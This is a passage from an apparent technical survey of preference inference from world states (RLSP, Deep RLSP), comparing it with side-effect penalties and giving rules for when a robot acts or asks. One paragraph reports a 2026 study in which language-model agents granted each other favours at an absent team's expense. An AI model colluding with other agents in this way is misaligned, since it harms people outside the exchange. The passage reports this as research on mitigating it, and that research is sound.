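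*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) addresses cases where two sources give strong evidence for conflicting preferences. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. At least one source must rest on a wrong model of her, and multiplying the two likelihoods would give every possible reward a very low probability. The paper's method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates agents that follow the reward inferred from each source, mixes their behaviour in random proportions, and infers a new reward from each mixture. The paper includes a proof that following any reward in the resulting distribution earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards.

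### Comparison with penalties on side effects

Penalties on side effects also favour leaving things alone, but they don't depend on what anyone wants. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates this weakness with a chemical plant. A penalty on the total mass of waste encourages the plant's controller to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more harmless waste. A strong penalty shuts the plant down, and a weak one may let it release the toxic waste. Designers often start with a strong penalty and lower it until the system becomes useful, but a single reduction may take the system from doing nothing to doing harm.

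An inferred reward can separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, as RLSP did when it used up the last battery to keep the train running. However, inferring the reward requires that someone has already acted in the environment. Shah did not test RLSP in the standard environments for side-effect penalties because no simulated person had acted in them. RLSP would have almost no evidence in a newly built, empty house, where a side-effect penalty would still work.

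More recent penalties still involve a trade-off. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed penalty strength with one that adjusts during operation, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant each other favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harm to that team cut the harm rate among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

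### Objections from 2019

Shah discussed the purpose of RLSP in one of two posts announced in CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), and readers challenged him in the forum discussion that followed. He had argued that a good penalty should prevent every catastrophe, still let the system do useful things, and not depend on human values. He doubted that the existing penalties could achieve even the first two aims at any strength. Inferring preferences gives up independence from human values to make it easier for the system to do useful things.

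One reader objected that the main purpose of such penalties is to prevent catastrophe, which RLSP doesn't attempt. Shah agreed that RLSP could not replace them. He wanted to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about people's preferences without giving them extra work. When asked what would prevent a catastrophe in a system that used RLSP, he suggested that the system might follow ordinary human norms and so avoid extreme actions. He admitted that RLSP solves none of the theoretical problems with that approach. He had also warned against making the inferred reward a system's overall goal, because the system can't do better than people did without a good model of their mistakes. Deep RLSP later gave another reason for this warning, because some of its inferred rewards produced worse behaviour when optimised more heavily.

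The same reader asked whether it would be better to record many people for months or years and apply IRL to the recordings. Shah expected this to work better than RLSP over the same period because it would have far more data. The reader replied that RLSP might cover a longer period for the same money, by extending its horizon. Shah still expected the recordings to work better. He saw one possible advantage in RLSP, that a reward favouring the present state might be harder for a system to exploit. But he conceded that slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the list of available actions would cause large errors in RLSP's reward, and guessed that IRL on recordings would be less fragile. He expected both methods to work badly if a system simply maximised the inferred reward.

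These were guesses, and no experiment has compared the two approaches directly. Lindner and colleagues' 2021 results favour the recordings, because Deep RLSP got worse beyond ten steps and so could not use a long horizon. Recordings would also resolve some of the misreadings. A camera would show the removal van arriving and Bob turning up the thermostat, although it would not show why Alice watered the cactus. A snapshot, however, is available on a robot's first day in a home, before anyone has recorded anything.

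Another reader doubted that a robot needs to simulate the past, since it could just avoid changes that are hard to undo. Shah answered that most of what people want done is also hard to undo. But he said simulating the past was probably not the best way to extract preferences from a state, and that he was not committed to it.

### When to ask

Shah's dissertation treats the inferred reward as an initial belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot decide what to ask about by using their slower sampling algorithm to find features whose weights are uncertain, or on which the room and the instruction clearly conflict.

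Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a rule for when the robot should stop and get more information. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\, 0\big)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $r$ ranges over the rewards Alice might have, and $Q_r$ is the total reward the robot could still expect if $r$ were correct. Suppose there is a 90% chance that throwing away a pile of papers gains 1, and a 10% chance that Alice needs them and it loses 5. The expected gain is 0.4, so a robot that maximised expected reward would throw them away. The penalty is 0.5 with $\lambda=1$, which brings the total to −0.1, so the robot waits. Because the penalty applies only when the robot picks an action, it can still begin a plan that might later require throwing papers away, and ask when it reaches that point.

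The robot also has to interpret the answers correctly. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure. The person prefers a path to the left edge because they wrongly believe that the robot will reappear on the right. Some methods would infer that the person values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy separately estimate the reward the person expects after the path ends, so their method accounts for the false belief and infers the correct goal.

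A few answers may be enough if the robot has good features. In *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, Wichers (2020) trained classifiers on 50 labelled examples to detect whether a simulated person was satisfied. The probability that a classifier ranked a satisfied case above an unsatisfied one was 0.93 with the internal activations of an agent that had learned to deal with this person, 0.80 with the raw image, and 0.60 with an autoencoder's features. Deep RLSP also gets its features from an autoencoder, so the 0.60 result is discouraging, although it comes from one small grid. To get more from each question, *CRED* (2026) designs environments in which the person's choice between two trajectories should be most informative.

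Developers can't assume that a system will learn on its own to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained language-model agents on examples of what not to do, and none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when it was unclear.

A practitioner could use the following procedure for each inferred preference:

1. If the preference is only to leave something alone, and doing so costs little, act on it. If Alice doesn't care about the vase after all, the robot has only walked a little further.
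2. Otherwise, estimate how likely the observed state would be if Alice didn't care, hadn't noticed or had no time. If it would be about as likely, discard the inference. This rules out a preference for dusty vases.
3. If an unfinished plan, another person or a recent change of mind could explain the state, ask. The moving boxes, the thermostat and the freezer all belong here.
4. If the preference conflicts with an instruction, follow the instruction for the things it mentions, and ask before sacrificing anything else. A request to tidy the floor settles what to do with the shirts but does not permit breaking the vase.
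5. If the preference suggests a new task, such as picking apples, do it only if it is easy to undo and doesn't delay what Alice has asked for. Otherwise, ask first.
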